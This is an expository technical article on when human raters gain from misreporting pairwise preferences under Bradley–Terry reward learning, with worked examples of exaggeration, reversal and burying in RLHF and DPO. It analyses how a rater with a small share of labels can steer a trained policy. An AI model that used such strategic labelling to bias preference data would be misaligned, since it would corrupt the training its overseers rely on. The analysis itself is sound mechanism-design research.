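# When misreporting pairwise comparisons pays off under Bradley–Terry reward learning

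## How pairwise choices become a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. A *rater* (also called a labeler or annotator) reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices, usually from many raters, and use them to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a number, its reward, which is higher for responses that tend to be chosen. Further training then shifts the language model toward responses with high reward. Most developers fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of sport and consumer choice that relates the chance that one response is chosen over another to the difference between their rewards.

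The procedure treats each choice as the rater's sincere preference. A rater who cares how the finished system behaves may have reason to misreport, either by overstating their certainty or by choosing a response they like less. Whether this helps them depends on how the procedure calculates rewards from choices and uses those rewards to shape the system's behaviour.

### From choices to rewards

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater chooses A over B is

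$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, and a learned reward has no absolute level. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) credits Ernst Zermelo with introducing the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry with rediscovering it in 1952.

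To fit the rewards, developers pool the choices. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times response $i$ beat response $j$, over all raters together, and let $n_{ij} = w_{ij}+w_{ji}$ be the number of comparisons between them. The fitted rewards are the ones that make the observed choices most probable, which means that they maximize the log-likelihood

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i<j}\big[w_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) + w_{ji}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\big] = \sum_i W_i r_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\log\big(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}\big),$$

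where $W_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$ is the total number of wins of response $i$. In the second form the raters' answers enter only through these totals. Nothing in it records who made which choice.

Differentiating with respect to $r_i$ and setting the result to zero gives the first-order condition:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The left side is the number of wins that response $i$ had in the data, and the right side is the number that the fitted model predicts for it. The two are equal for every response at the optimum. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats reward learning as a form of voting, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this identity for a whole population of raters and trace it back to Zermelo. They use it to show that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, a response's average chance of beating a randomly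 drawn rival. This result assumes that the win rate is known for every pair and that each response has its own free reward parameter.

An invented data set illustrates the condition. It has three responses and ten comparisons of each pair. A beats B by 6 to 4, A beats C by 7 to 3, and B beats C by 9 to 1, so A and B have 13 wins each and C has 4. We fix C's reward at zero. A and B have equal totals over equal numbers of comparisons, so they get the same reward $x$. A's predicted wins are then 5 against B and $10\,\sigma(x)$ against C. Setting their sum equal to 13 gives $\sigma(x)=0.8$, so $x=\ln 4\approx 1.39$.

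Raters preferred A to B, but the fitted model scores them equally because B's large margin over C offsets its loss to A. The model predicts splits of 5–5, 8–2 and 8–2, which match all three win totals but not the actual split for any pair. A rater's answer about B and C can therefore affect whether A or B ranks higher, and a rater who understands this can try to influence that ranking through other comparisons as well as the direct one.

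*Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) points out that the likelihood has no maximum for certain sets of comparisons. In the simplest case, one of two responses wins every comparison between them. A larger reward gap then always makes the observed results more probable, so the fitted gap grows without limit. Penalizing large rewards or stopping training early keeps the rewards finite.

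Reward data is also sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where raters had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward data, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with about $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate reward for each. Developers therefore train a neural network that computes the reward from the text, so one rater's answer also changes the rewards of similar responses that the rater never saw. The exact matching of win totals applies only when every response has its own free reward. That case is the natural place to start because each answer's effect can be traced by hand.

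### From rewards to a policy

A language model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$, is a *policy*. Developers begin with a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training, and look for a new policy that earns high reward without moving too far from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

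$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, averaged over prompts, measures how far the new policy has departed from the old one. The *KL coefficient* $\beta$ sets the price of departing, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.)

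The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts. The first term does not depend on the choice of $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the whole rescaled.

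Suppose the reference policy in the invented example produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\beta=1$. The rewards multiply the probabilities of A and B by 4 and that of C by 1, which gives 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5. Dividing these by their sum, 2.5, gives the trained policy's probabilities.

| Response | Wins out of 20 | Learned reward | Reference policy | Trained policy ($\beta=1$) |
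|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| B | 13 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A and B have the same reward, but B remains one and a half times as likely as A because it started that way. A rater who influences the reward model is therefore changing a multiplier on the starting probabilities, and how much the rater gains from this depends on what those probabilities are.

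Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It rests on solving the formula above for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the old likelihood with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the place of the reward, and one can maximize it over policies directly. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

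$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The optimum has the same fitted gaps and therefore the same policy. This matches the table, where $\log(0.32/0.20)$ and $\log(0.48/0.30)$ are both 0.47, $\log(0.20/0.50)$ is −0.92, and the difference is again 1.39.

This equivalence holds only if the policy can represent any distribution over responses, the reference gives every response some probability, and training reaches the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe how practice falls short of this in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods. DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. It also tends to overfit when all comparisons of a pair favor the same response, and it needs data that cover the responses the policy might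 produce. DPO is still vulnerable to misreporting. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that DPO inherits the problem of aggregating different people's preferences, because it only replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one.

### What the rater stands to gain

Suppose that rater $i$ has true rewards $r_i(x,y)$ of their own, which record how much they value each response. Their payoff from a policy is the expected value, by those rewards, of what the policy produces:

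$$U_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_i(x,y)\Big].$$

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a labeler's utility this way and extends it to tasks with several steps by adding up the rewards from each step. The KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy is part of the developer's objective but not the labeler's utility.

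A rater might instead want the reward model to be accurate, or to score their favourite highly. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier work by Hao and Duan, in which labelers try to influence the estimated reward function, and argue that people care about what the system does. The two aims can diverge even in the three-response example. A rater whose true rewards are 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C values the reference policy at $0.2\times2+0.5\times1=0.90$ and the trained policy at $0.32\times2+0.20\times1=0.84$. Training has already left them slightly worse off because much of the probability that C lost went to B, which they consider worthless.

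If two answers in the data change so that A beats C by 8 to 2 and B beats C by 10 to 0, A and B each have 14 wins. Their reward rises to $\ln 9\approx2.20$, and the policy's probabilities for A, B and C become 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10. The policy now produces A more often, but the rater's payoff falls to 0.82, which a rater who tracked only the reward of their favourite response would miss.

A self-interested rater misreports only when doing so raises this payoff, and may well answer honestly on most pairs. A saboteur wants the policy to be bad even if that harms them too, while a careless rater makes errors unintentionally.

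### Two benchmarks of honesty

Such a rater can adjust their answers in two ways. *Exaggeration* is always choosing the response they prefer, whereas an honest rater under the model would sometimes choose the other. *Reversal* is choosing the response they like less. Whether either is a misreport depends on what an honest rater would have done, and researchers use two accounts of that.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. An honest rater answers at random with the probabilities implied by their true rewards, while a misreporting rater uses the probabilities implied by a false set of rewards. They call a method *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting in this way instead of answering honestly.

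The rater with rewards of 2, 0 and 1 would then choose A over B 88% of the time, A over C 73% of the time, and C over B 73% of the time. Over ten comparisons of each pair, honest answers give A about 16.1 wins on average, C 10 and B 3.9. Exaggeration gives A 20, C 10 and B none. It shifts nearly four wins from B, the rater's last choice, to A, their first. C's total stays the same because its extra wins over B offset its extra losses to A. Exaggeration changes the answers most on the closest pairs, giving the preferred option 2.7 more wins per ten comparisons where the gap in true rewards is 1, and 1.2 more where the gap is 2.

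Under the other benchmark, an honest rater always picks the response they prefer. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula can still hold for the population. In their model, each annotator compares the two responses by a shared score plus a personal bias. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other has exactly the Bradley–Terry form. They add that the same formula can be derived by keeping the scores fixed and making the comparison random. A good fit to pooled data therefore doesn't show whether individual annotators choose randomly or always pick the response they prefer.

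Exaggeration is a misreport only under the random benchmark. Under the deterministic benchmark it is honest, and it is hard to blame a rater who was asked which response was better and answered truthfully each time. Whether reversal is a misreport also depends on the benchmark. A deterministic rater who deliberately picks the response they like less has misreported with that one answer. An honest random rater sometimes picks the response they like less (27% of the time at a gap of 1), so they misreport only if they do so more often than that.

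Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by the probabilities from which a rater answers. They do not let raters flip labels after the random draw, because that would make it hard to distinguish manipulation from a rater correcting their own noise. This practical argument has some merit, but it does not show that people's honest answers are random, as the benchmark assumes. A result about the gains from "misreporting" may therefore describe raters who are simply decisive. The data seldom show which is the case, because a rater who sees each pair once gives only one answer, and a choice of A over B looks the same whether it came from chance, habit or a deliberate strategy.

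## Two responses and one biased rater: what a share of the data buys

The smallest case has one prompt and two responses, A and B. The other raters together choose A at a rate $q$. One more rater supplies a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons and chooses A at a rate $m$. Pooling all the answers gives A a win rate of

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\, m.$$

Two responses leave only one reward gap to fit, and the first-order condition sets the predicted win rate equal to the observed one. The learned gap is therefore the log-odds of $p$:

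$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In an invented example, one rater's true reward for A exceeds that for B by 1, while the other raters choose A 40% of the time. Under the random benchmark, the first rater's honest answer favours A with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$. If that rater supplies a tenth of the comparisons, honest answers give a pooled rate of $0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.731=0.433$ for A, and always choosing A raises it to 0.46. This narrows the learned reward gap, A minus B, from −0.27 to −0.16, so B still has the higher learned reward.

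### How large a share changes the winner

A gets the higher learned reward once $p$ passes one half. Solving for the share gives

$$\alpha > \frac{\tfrac12-q}{m-q},$$

which applies when the others lean toward B and the rater chooses A more than half the time. With $q=0.4$ the honest rater needs 30.2% of the comparisons and the exaggerating rater needs 16.7%. Both figures depend heavily on how evenly the others split.

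| Rate at which others choose A | Share needed if honest (true gap 1) | Share needed if always choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| 45% | 17.8% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 37.5% |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the rater can change the outcome only by exaggerating. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show why this matters when developers train without a KL penalty. In their example, two groups of evaluators of almost equal size disagree about two responses. The trained policy always produces the response with slightly more support, so if a response's win rate rises from just below one half to just above it, the probability of that response jumps from 0 to 1.

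Noise among the other raters lowers the thresholds too. If half of their answers in the invented case were coin flips, their rate would rise from 40% to 45%, and the exaggerating rater would need 9.1% of the data instead of 16.7%. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations record no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leans in particular directions, so it does not necessarily pull every close pair toward an even split, as coin flips would. In either case, a rater with firm views has more influence when the others are partly guessing.

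### What exaggeration earns

Now let the reference policy produce A and B equally often and set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 1. The trained policy then produces A with probability $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, which is just $p$. Let the rater value B at 0 and A at $g$, so that the payoff is $g\,p$. Exaggeration raises $m$ from $\sigma(g)$ to 1 and leaves everything else alone, so the gain is

$$\Delta U = \alpha\, g\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big) = \frac{\alpha\, g}{1+e^{g}}.$$

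For the rater with a tenth of the data and a gap of 1, the gain is 0.027. It doesn't depend on the others' rate $q$, because at $\beta=1$ each extra answer for A raises A's probability by the same amount.

The gain does depend on how strongly the rater feels.

| True gap $g$ | Honest rate of choosing A | Gain divided by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
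| 1.28 | 78% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.03 |

Setting the derivative of $g/(1+e^g)$ to zero gives $e^g(g-1)=1$, whose solution is $g\approx1.28$. The maximum equals $g-1$, or about 0.28. A nearly indifferent rater could change almost half of their answers but hardly cares which response the policy produces. Under this model, a rater with a very strong preference also has little reason to lie. Each comparison allows them only one vote, and they already choose A almost every time when answering honestly, so exaggerating would change almost nothing.

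Without the hypothetical rater, A's win rate would be 0.40. Honest answers raise it by 0.033 and exaggerated ones by 0.060, so always choosing A has about 1.8 times the effect of answering honestly. If the other raters choose A 90% of the time, honest answers from the same rater lower A's win rate from 0.90 to 0.883, even though the rater prefers A, because 73% support is weaker than the others' 90%. Always choosing A raises the rate to 0.91. This may be the most natural reason for mild supporters of a popular response to exaggerate.

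At $\beta=1$ with an even reference policy, a rater's answers can account for at most $\alpha$ of A's probability. Kim and colleagues propose that training methods should meet a weaker limit, under which a group can make its favourite response certain only if it makes up the whole population. They prove that RLHF without regularization violates even this weaker limit. The two-response policy at $\beta=1$ satisfies it because the policy's probability of choosing A equals A's pooled win rate. Other values of $\beta$ change the size of the gain but not its sign.

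The pooled fit does not penalize the rater for exaggerating. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) starts from the same linear average, with labelers who report a probability for each pair instead of a single choice. It compares their incentive to exaggerate to that of a user who rates something 0 or 10 to pull the overall score toward their real opinion, and to the "wet bias" of forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. Its remedy cuts each labeler's weight in later rounds in proportion to the squared error between the reported probability and customers' eventual preference. A labeler who believes that customers will prefer A with probability 0.731 expects a squared error of 0.197 from reporting that number and 0.269 from reporting 1, so honest reporting preserves more weight. This works because the labelers want weight and because their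 reports can eventually be checked against customers' preferences. A rater whose tastes differ from the customers' would lose weight even when reporting those tastes honestly.

### Why choosing B never helps

With two responses, the rater cannot gain by choosing B more often. For any $\beta$ and any reference policy that sometimes produces both responses, the odds of A in the trained policy are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

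The right side rises with $p$, and $p$ rises with $m$, so each answer the rater moves from A to B makes A less likely and lowers the payoff $g\,\pi(A)$. There is no third response to make up the loss. The best choice is therefore $m=1$ whatever the others do, so the rater doesn't need to know $q$.

This agrees with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classical result about voting that Kleine Buening and colleagues use in one of their proofs. As they state it, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between two fixed alternatives. With only two responses, the second condition holds, so the theorem does not rule out a strategyproof rule that pools raters. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit is strategyproof in this case if an honest rater always names the response they prefer, as in the theorem and under the deterministic benchmark. The exaggeration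 that produces the gain in the table above counts as misreporting only under the random benchmark.

The result also depends on what the rater wants. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) gives an example in which labelers want the aggregate to match their own opinion. One labeler gives A a probability of 0.6, and all the others give it 0.2. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability that anyone assigned to each response and rescales the results to sum to one. Honest reports produce minimums of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the aggregate for A is 1/3. If the first labeler reports 13/15 instead of 0.6, the minimum for B falls to 2/15 and the aggregate for A becomes 0.6.

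The labeler does this alone, no matter how many others there are, because a minimum rule lets a single extreme report set the value. Under the pooled average, the same labeler would have to supply half of the data to raise A to 0.6, even when reporting 1.

The labeler in that example also stops at 13/15, because anything higher would overshoot. A rater who wants the best expected output has no such stopping point. The two aims can call for opposite answers. The earlier rater had an honest rate of 0.731 and colleagues who choose A 90% of the time. If this rater wanted the policy to produce A about 73% of the time, they would do best to choose B in every comparison, which would lower the pooled rate to 0.81. With two responses, reversal is useless only for a rater who wants the policy to produce their preferred response as often as possible.

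### Share of a pair and share of a dataset

The $\alpha$ in these formulas is the rater's share of the comparisons on one pair, which can be far larger than their share of the whole dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes preferences collected from 3,603 annotators, who were instructed to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, or about 0.03% of the data if the average is close to the median. The busiest annotator completed 249 conversations against a median of 26, so even they probably supplied well under 1%.

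A rater's share of the labels can be much larger on a single item than across the whole dataset. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines how much pools of annotators disagree and reports how several public datasets divide up the work. In MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, so each person supplied a quarter of the labels on every pair they judged. PRISM assigned one participant to each conversation, and no two people rated the same item, so each rater supplied all the labels on every pair they judged.

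How a rater's labels are spread across prompts affects which response wins more than it affects the average payoff. Suppose 1,000 equally common prompts each have one pair of responses, and each pair gets ten labels. One rater gives 100 of the 10,000 labels, and that rater's true gap is 1 on every prompt. The other raters choose A 40% of the time. All rates are long-run averages.

| How the rater's 100 labels fall | Share of each pair | Average gain over all prompts | Prompts where exaggeration changes the winner |
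|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each of 100 pairs | 10% | 0.0027 | 0 |
| Two labels on each of 50 pairs | 20% | 0.0027 | 50 |
| All ten labels on each of 10 pairs | 100% | 0.0027 | 0 |

At $\beta=1$ the gain is proportional to the share, so spreading labels thinly over many prompts gives the rater the same total gain as concentrating them on a few. In the last column, exaggeration changes the winner only at intermediate shares, where it does so on all 50 prompts. A rater with 10% of a pair's labels falls short of the 16.7% threshold, and a rater with all of them already makes A the winner by answering honestly. A developer who checks that no rater supplies more than 1% of a dataset therefore learns little about whether any rater is pivotal.

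A rater who can decide individual pairs does not necessarily control a broader result. *Whose Gold?* compares the majority labels of MultiPref's crowdworkers with those of its experts and finds that 29.8% of items reverse. Yet the ranking of the six language models in the data did not change under four of five conventions for handling ties. A leaderboard averages over every item, but a policy has to answer each prompt separately, so a stable ranking does little to help someone who asks one of the prompts whose label reversed.

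### The only rater of a pair

When one person supplies every label on a pair, $\alpha=1$ and the pooled rate is the rater's own. If the rater answers honestly and often enough, the learned gap is close to the true one. If the rater always chooses A, then $p=1$ and the log-odds are infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy in this case never produces B, whatever the KL coefficient $\beta$. An infinite gap divided by any finite $\beta$ is still infinite, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near its reference has no effect.

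Honest raters cause the same problem when labels are scarce. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of the best response with the second and only one with the third. The third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. The fitted reward gap between the two is infinite whichever wins, and if the third response wins, the policy settles on it even though its true reward is 0.

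A sole rater who labels a pair once therefore can't make the fit more extreme than an honest answer would. With a true gap of 1, always choosing A removes the 27% chance that their honest answer would have favoured B. The gain is 0.269, which matches the earlier formula at $\alpha=1$ and here holds for every $\beta$. Repeated labels of the same pair distinguish the two kinds of rater. An honest rater with a gap of 1 chooses A ten times in a row only about 4% of the time, while the exaggerating rater always does.

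Subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac12(r_A-r_B)^2$ from the log-likelihood reduces how much a sole rater can exaggerate the fitted reward gap, but sets no fixed ceiling. When the true gap is 1, a rater who chooses A ten times out of ten gets a fitted gap of 1.63, while one who chooses A at exactly the honest rate gets 0.68. With a hundred answers, the gaps are 3.36 and 0.95. As the number of answers increases, the honest fit settles near the true gap, while the exaggerated one keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of that number.

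Stopping training early has a similar effect. When every answer favours A, each gradient step widens the gap $\Delta$ in proportion to $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, so the gap grows ever more slowly. Reaching a gap of 6 from zero takes about 18 times as long as reaching a gap of 3.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting protects ordinary RLHF in practice, since a reward model that has not fully fitted the labels assigns only moderate gaps. DPO has no reward model and so loses that protection. Their alternative, IPO, replaces the unbounded log-odds with the win rate. For a single pair, it sets the log of A's odds, relative to the reference policy, to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With a sole rater, $\beta=1$ and an even reference, always choosing A raises its probability from 0.56 to 0.62 under IPO, compared with 0.73 to 1 under DPO. Exaggeration still helps the rater, but much less, and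 part of the difference arises because the same $\beta$ restrains the policy more under IPO.

Other remedies work on the labels or on the model's confidence. Zhu and colleagues smooth the data by gradually replacing the recorded choices with the reward model's own predictions, so that the fit depends on well-covered pairs and is largely unaffected by a pair that appears once. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that rules out a predicted preference of exactly 100%. Both methods are meant for honest noise, but they would also reduce a strategic rater's influence on a pair labelled once. Smoothing offers less protection against a rater who labels the same pair many times, because a method that doesn't record who gave each answer counts twenty identical answers from one person as good coverage.

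### What the two-response model leaves out

The thresholds above treat win rates as exact, but a real pair may have only a handful of labels. Suppose that four people each label the pair once, as in MultiPref. Three of them choose A with probability 0.4, and the fourth is the invented rater, who supplies a quarter of the labels. By the long-run formula, A should lose if this rater is honest and win if they exaggerate. With only one label from each person, A wins 47% of the time if the rater is honest and 57% if they always choose A, counting a tie as half a win. Exaggerating therefore raises A's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, rather than determining the outcome. The average gain at $\beta=1$ is unaffected, because the policy matches the observed win rate, which is correct on average.

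Raters rarely know how others have answered. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) argues that voting studies are too pessimistic when they assume the manipulator knows all the other votes. Here, a rater who doesn't know $q$ still has reason to exaggerate, since choosing A is best for every $q$. But when only the winner matters, not knowing $q$ affects whether exaggerating is worth the effort. A rater with a fifth of the labels and a true gap of 1 changes the winner by exaggerating only if $q$ lies between 37.5% and 44.2%. If they think every $q$ from 20% to 60% is equally likely, the chance of that is about one in six.

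The largest omission from the two-response model is that real reward models share features across responses. Suppose two pairs are so alike in a network's features that they get the same reward gap. One rater supplies all ten labels on the first pair, and other raters supply ninety on the second. The gap then depends on the pooled rate over all hundred labels, so the first rater's effective share falls from 100% to 10%.

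## Three responses: when reversing an honest preference pays

With two responses, a rater who prefers A can hurt B only by choosing A over it, which an honest rater already does. A third response, C, adds a comparison between B and C, and B's wins in that comparison raise its learned reward without helping A. A rater who wants A to finish first therefore has a reason to choose C over B even if they like B better. Voting theorists call this *burying*, which means ranking a strong rival below an option the voter likes less.

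The motive to misreport is clearest when the developer trains without a KL penalty, so that the policy always produces the response with the highest learned reward. The rater then cares only about which response ranks first.

### Why the fitted rewards follow total wins

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. When the candidates are responses, a response's Borda total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins.

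The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the same totals if raters compare every pair equally often. Let $p_{ij}$ be the pooled rate at which response $i$ beats response $j$, and let $W_i=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}$ now stand for the sum of $i$'s win rates. The first-order condition sets $W_i$ equal to the sum of the predicted rates. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, gives

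$$W_i+\tfrac12=\sum_j \sigma(r_i-r_j)=f(r_i),\qquad f(t)=\sum_j\sigma(t-r_j).$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response and rises with $t$, so a response with a larger win total has a higher reward.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for RLHF with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's model, the hidden context settles each choice, with ties split evenly. Random noise can count as part of the context, so the result holds whether raters choose randomly or always pick what they prefer. It also holds with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ on large rewards, which adds $\lambda t$ to $f$ and leaves $f$ increasing.

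The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value for each response. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and differed from the responses' average utility.

They also show that a response's Borda count is the average, over raters, of its position in each rater's own ranking. If both answer honestly, a rater who likes B almost as much as A has the same effect on B's score as one who finds B barely better than C. The second rater can lower B's score by burying B below C.

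### One rater and a close race

In an invented example, the other raters choose A over B 48% of the time, A over C 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Their win totals are 1.28 for A, 1.32 for B and 0.40 for C, so B leads A by 0.04. One more rater supplies a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons on each pair. This rater prefers A to B and B to C, and when honest always chooses the response they prefer.

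The rater's honest answers give A two wins and B one, a margin of one win for A. Pooled with the others' answers, they put A on top if

$$\alpha > 0.04\,(1-\alpha),\qquad\text{that is, } \alpha>\frac{0.04}{1.04}\approx 3.85\%.$$

If the rater chooses C over B instead, A still has two wins from them and B has none. This doubles the margin, so the condition becomes $2\alpha>0.04\,(1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha>0.04/2.04\approx1.96\%$. A rater with 2% of the comparisons falls between the two thresholds.

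| Response | Others alone | With honest answers ($\alpha=2\%$) | With C chosen over B ($\alpha=2\%$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2800 | 1.2944 | 1.2944 |
| B | 1.3200 | 1.3136 | 1.2936 |
| C | 0.4000 | 0.3920 | 0.4120 |

The reversal does not change A's total and lowers B's by 0.02, just enough to put A first. B's learned reward goes from about 0.029 above A's to about 0.001 below it. This small change switches an unpenalized policy from always producing B to always producing A. A policy held close to its reference would barely change, and C would gain some of the probability that B lost.

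B still wins both of its direct comparisons in the pooled data, beating A 51% of the time and C 78% of the time. The fit puts A first anyway because A beats C slightly more often than B does. A developer who checks the rater for circular answers will find none, since choosing A over B, A over C and C over B fits the ranking A, C, B.

Combining exaggeration with reversal helps a rater more than exaggeration alone. Suppose the same rater has true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Under the random benchmark, honest answers favour A over B by only 0.61 wins, and the rater needs 6.1% of the comparisons to put A first. Always choosing the preferred response lowers this to 3.85%, and also choosing C over B lowers it to 1.96%.

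A rater can also gain by promoting their second choice when they see that their favourite has no chance. If they rank the responses C, A, B, honest answers give A one win and B none. Choosing A over C gives A a second win and lowers the threshold from 3.85% to 1.96%, exactly as burying did for the first rater. Voters can also make both moves at once. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes a ballot that moves an acceptable contender to the top and its rival to the bottom.

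### A published example, put to another use

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from the link to Borda that annotators may have an incentive to misreport. They cite Michael Dummett's 1998 article on the Borda count in support but don't work through an example. However, the example they built to show that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility also illustrates this incentive well.

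It has three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and three kinds of rater.

| Share of raters | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Response *a* beats both *b* and *c* 60% to 40%, and *b* beats *c* 90% to 10%. The win totals are 1.2 for *a*, 1.3 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks *b* first, even though *a* wins both of its comparisons and has the highest average utility.

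The raters who favour *a* could change this by choosing *c* over *b*. Slightly more than a sixth of them would be enough, since they need to take more than 0.1 from *b*'s total. Every rater who favours *a* would gain 7. Average utility over all raters would also rise, from 2.8 to 6, but the other 40% would get a response that is worthless to them. Burying *b* is dishonest, but here it corrects a poor aggregate, and anyone who wants to prevent it should consider what honest answers would produce.

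Distributional preference learning, the paper's remedy, fits a spread of rewards to each response instead of a single number, and a wide spread signals hidden context. In one version of the method, the text explained 53% of the variation in reward on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, against 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone. The method is good at detecting large divides like this. But a lone rater who buries B in the earlier example moves B's win rate over C from 80.4% to 78.4%, and a method that doesn't record who gave each answer would have trouble distinguishing that shift from ordinary disagreement.

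### How much honest influence the lie is worth

According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences, of which Borda was a member, experimented with his voting method and gave it up because voters could manipulate it. Borda replied to the criticism, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

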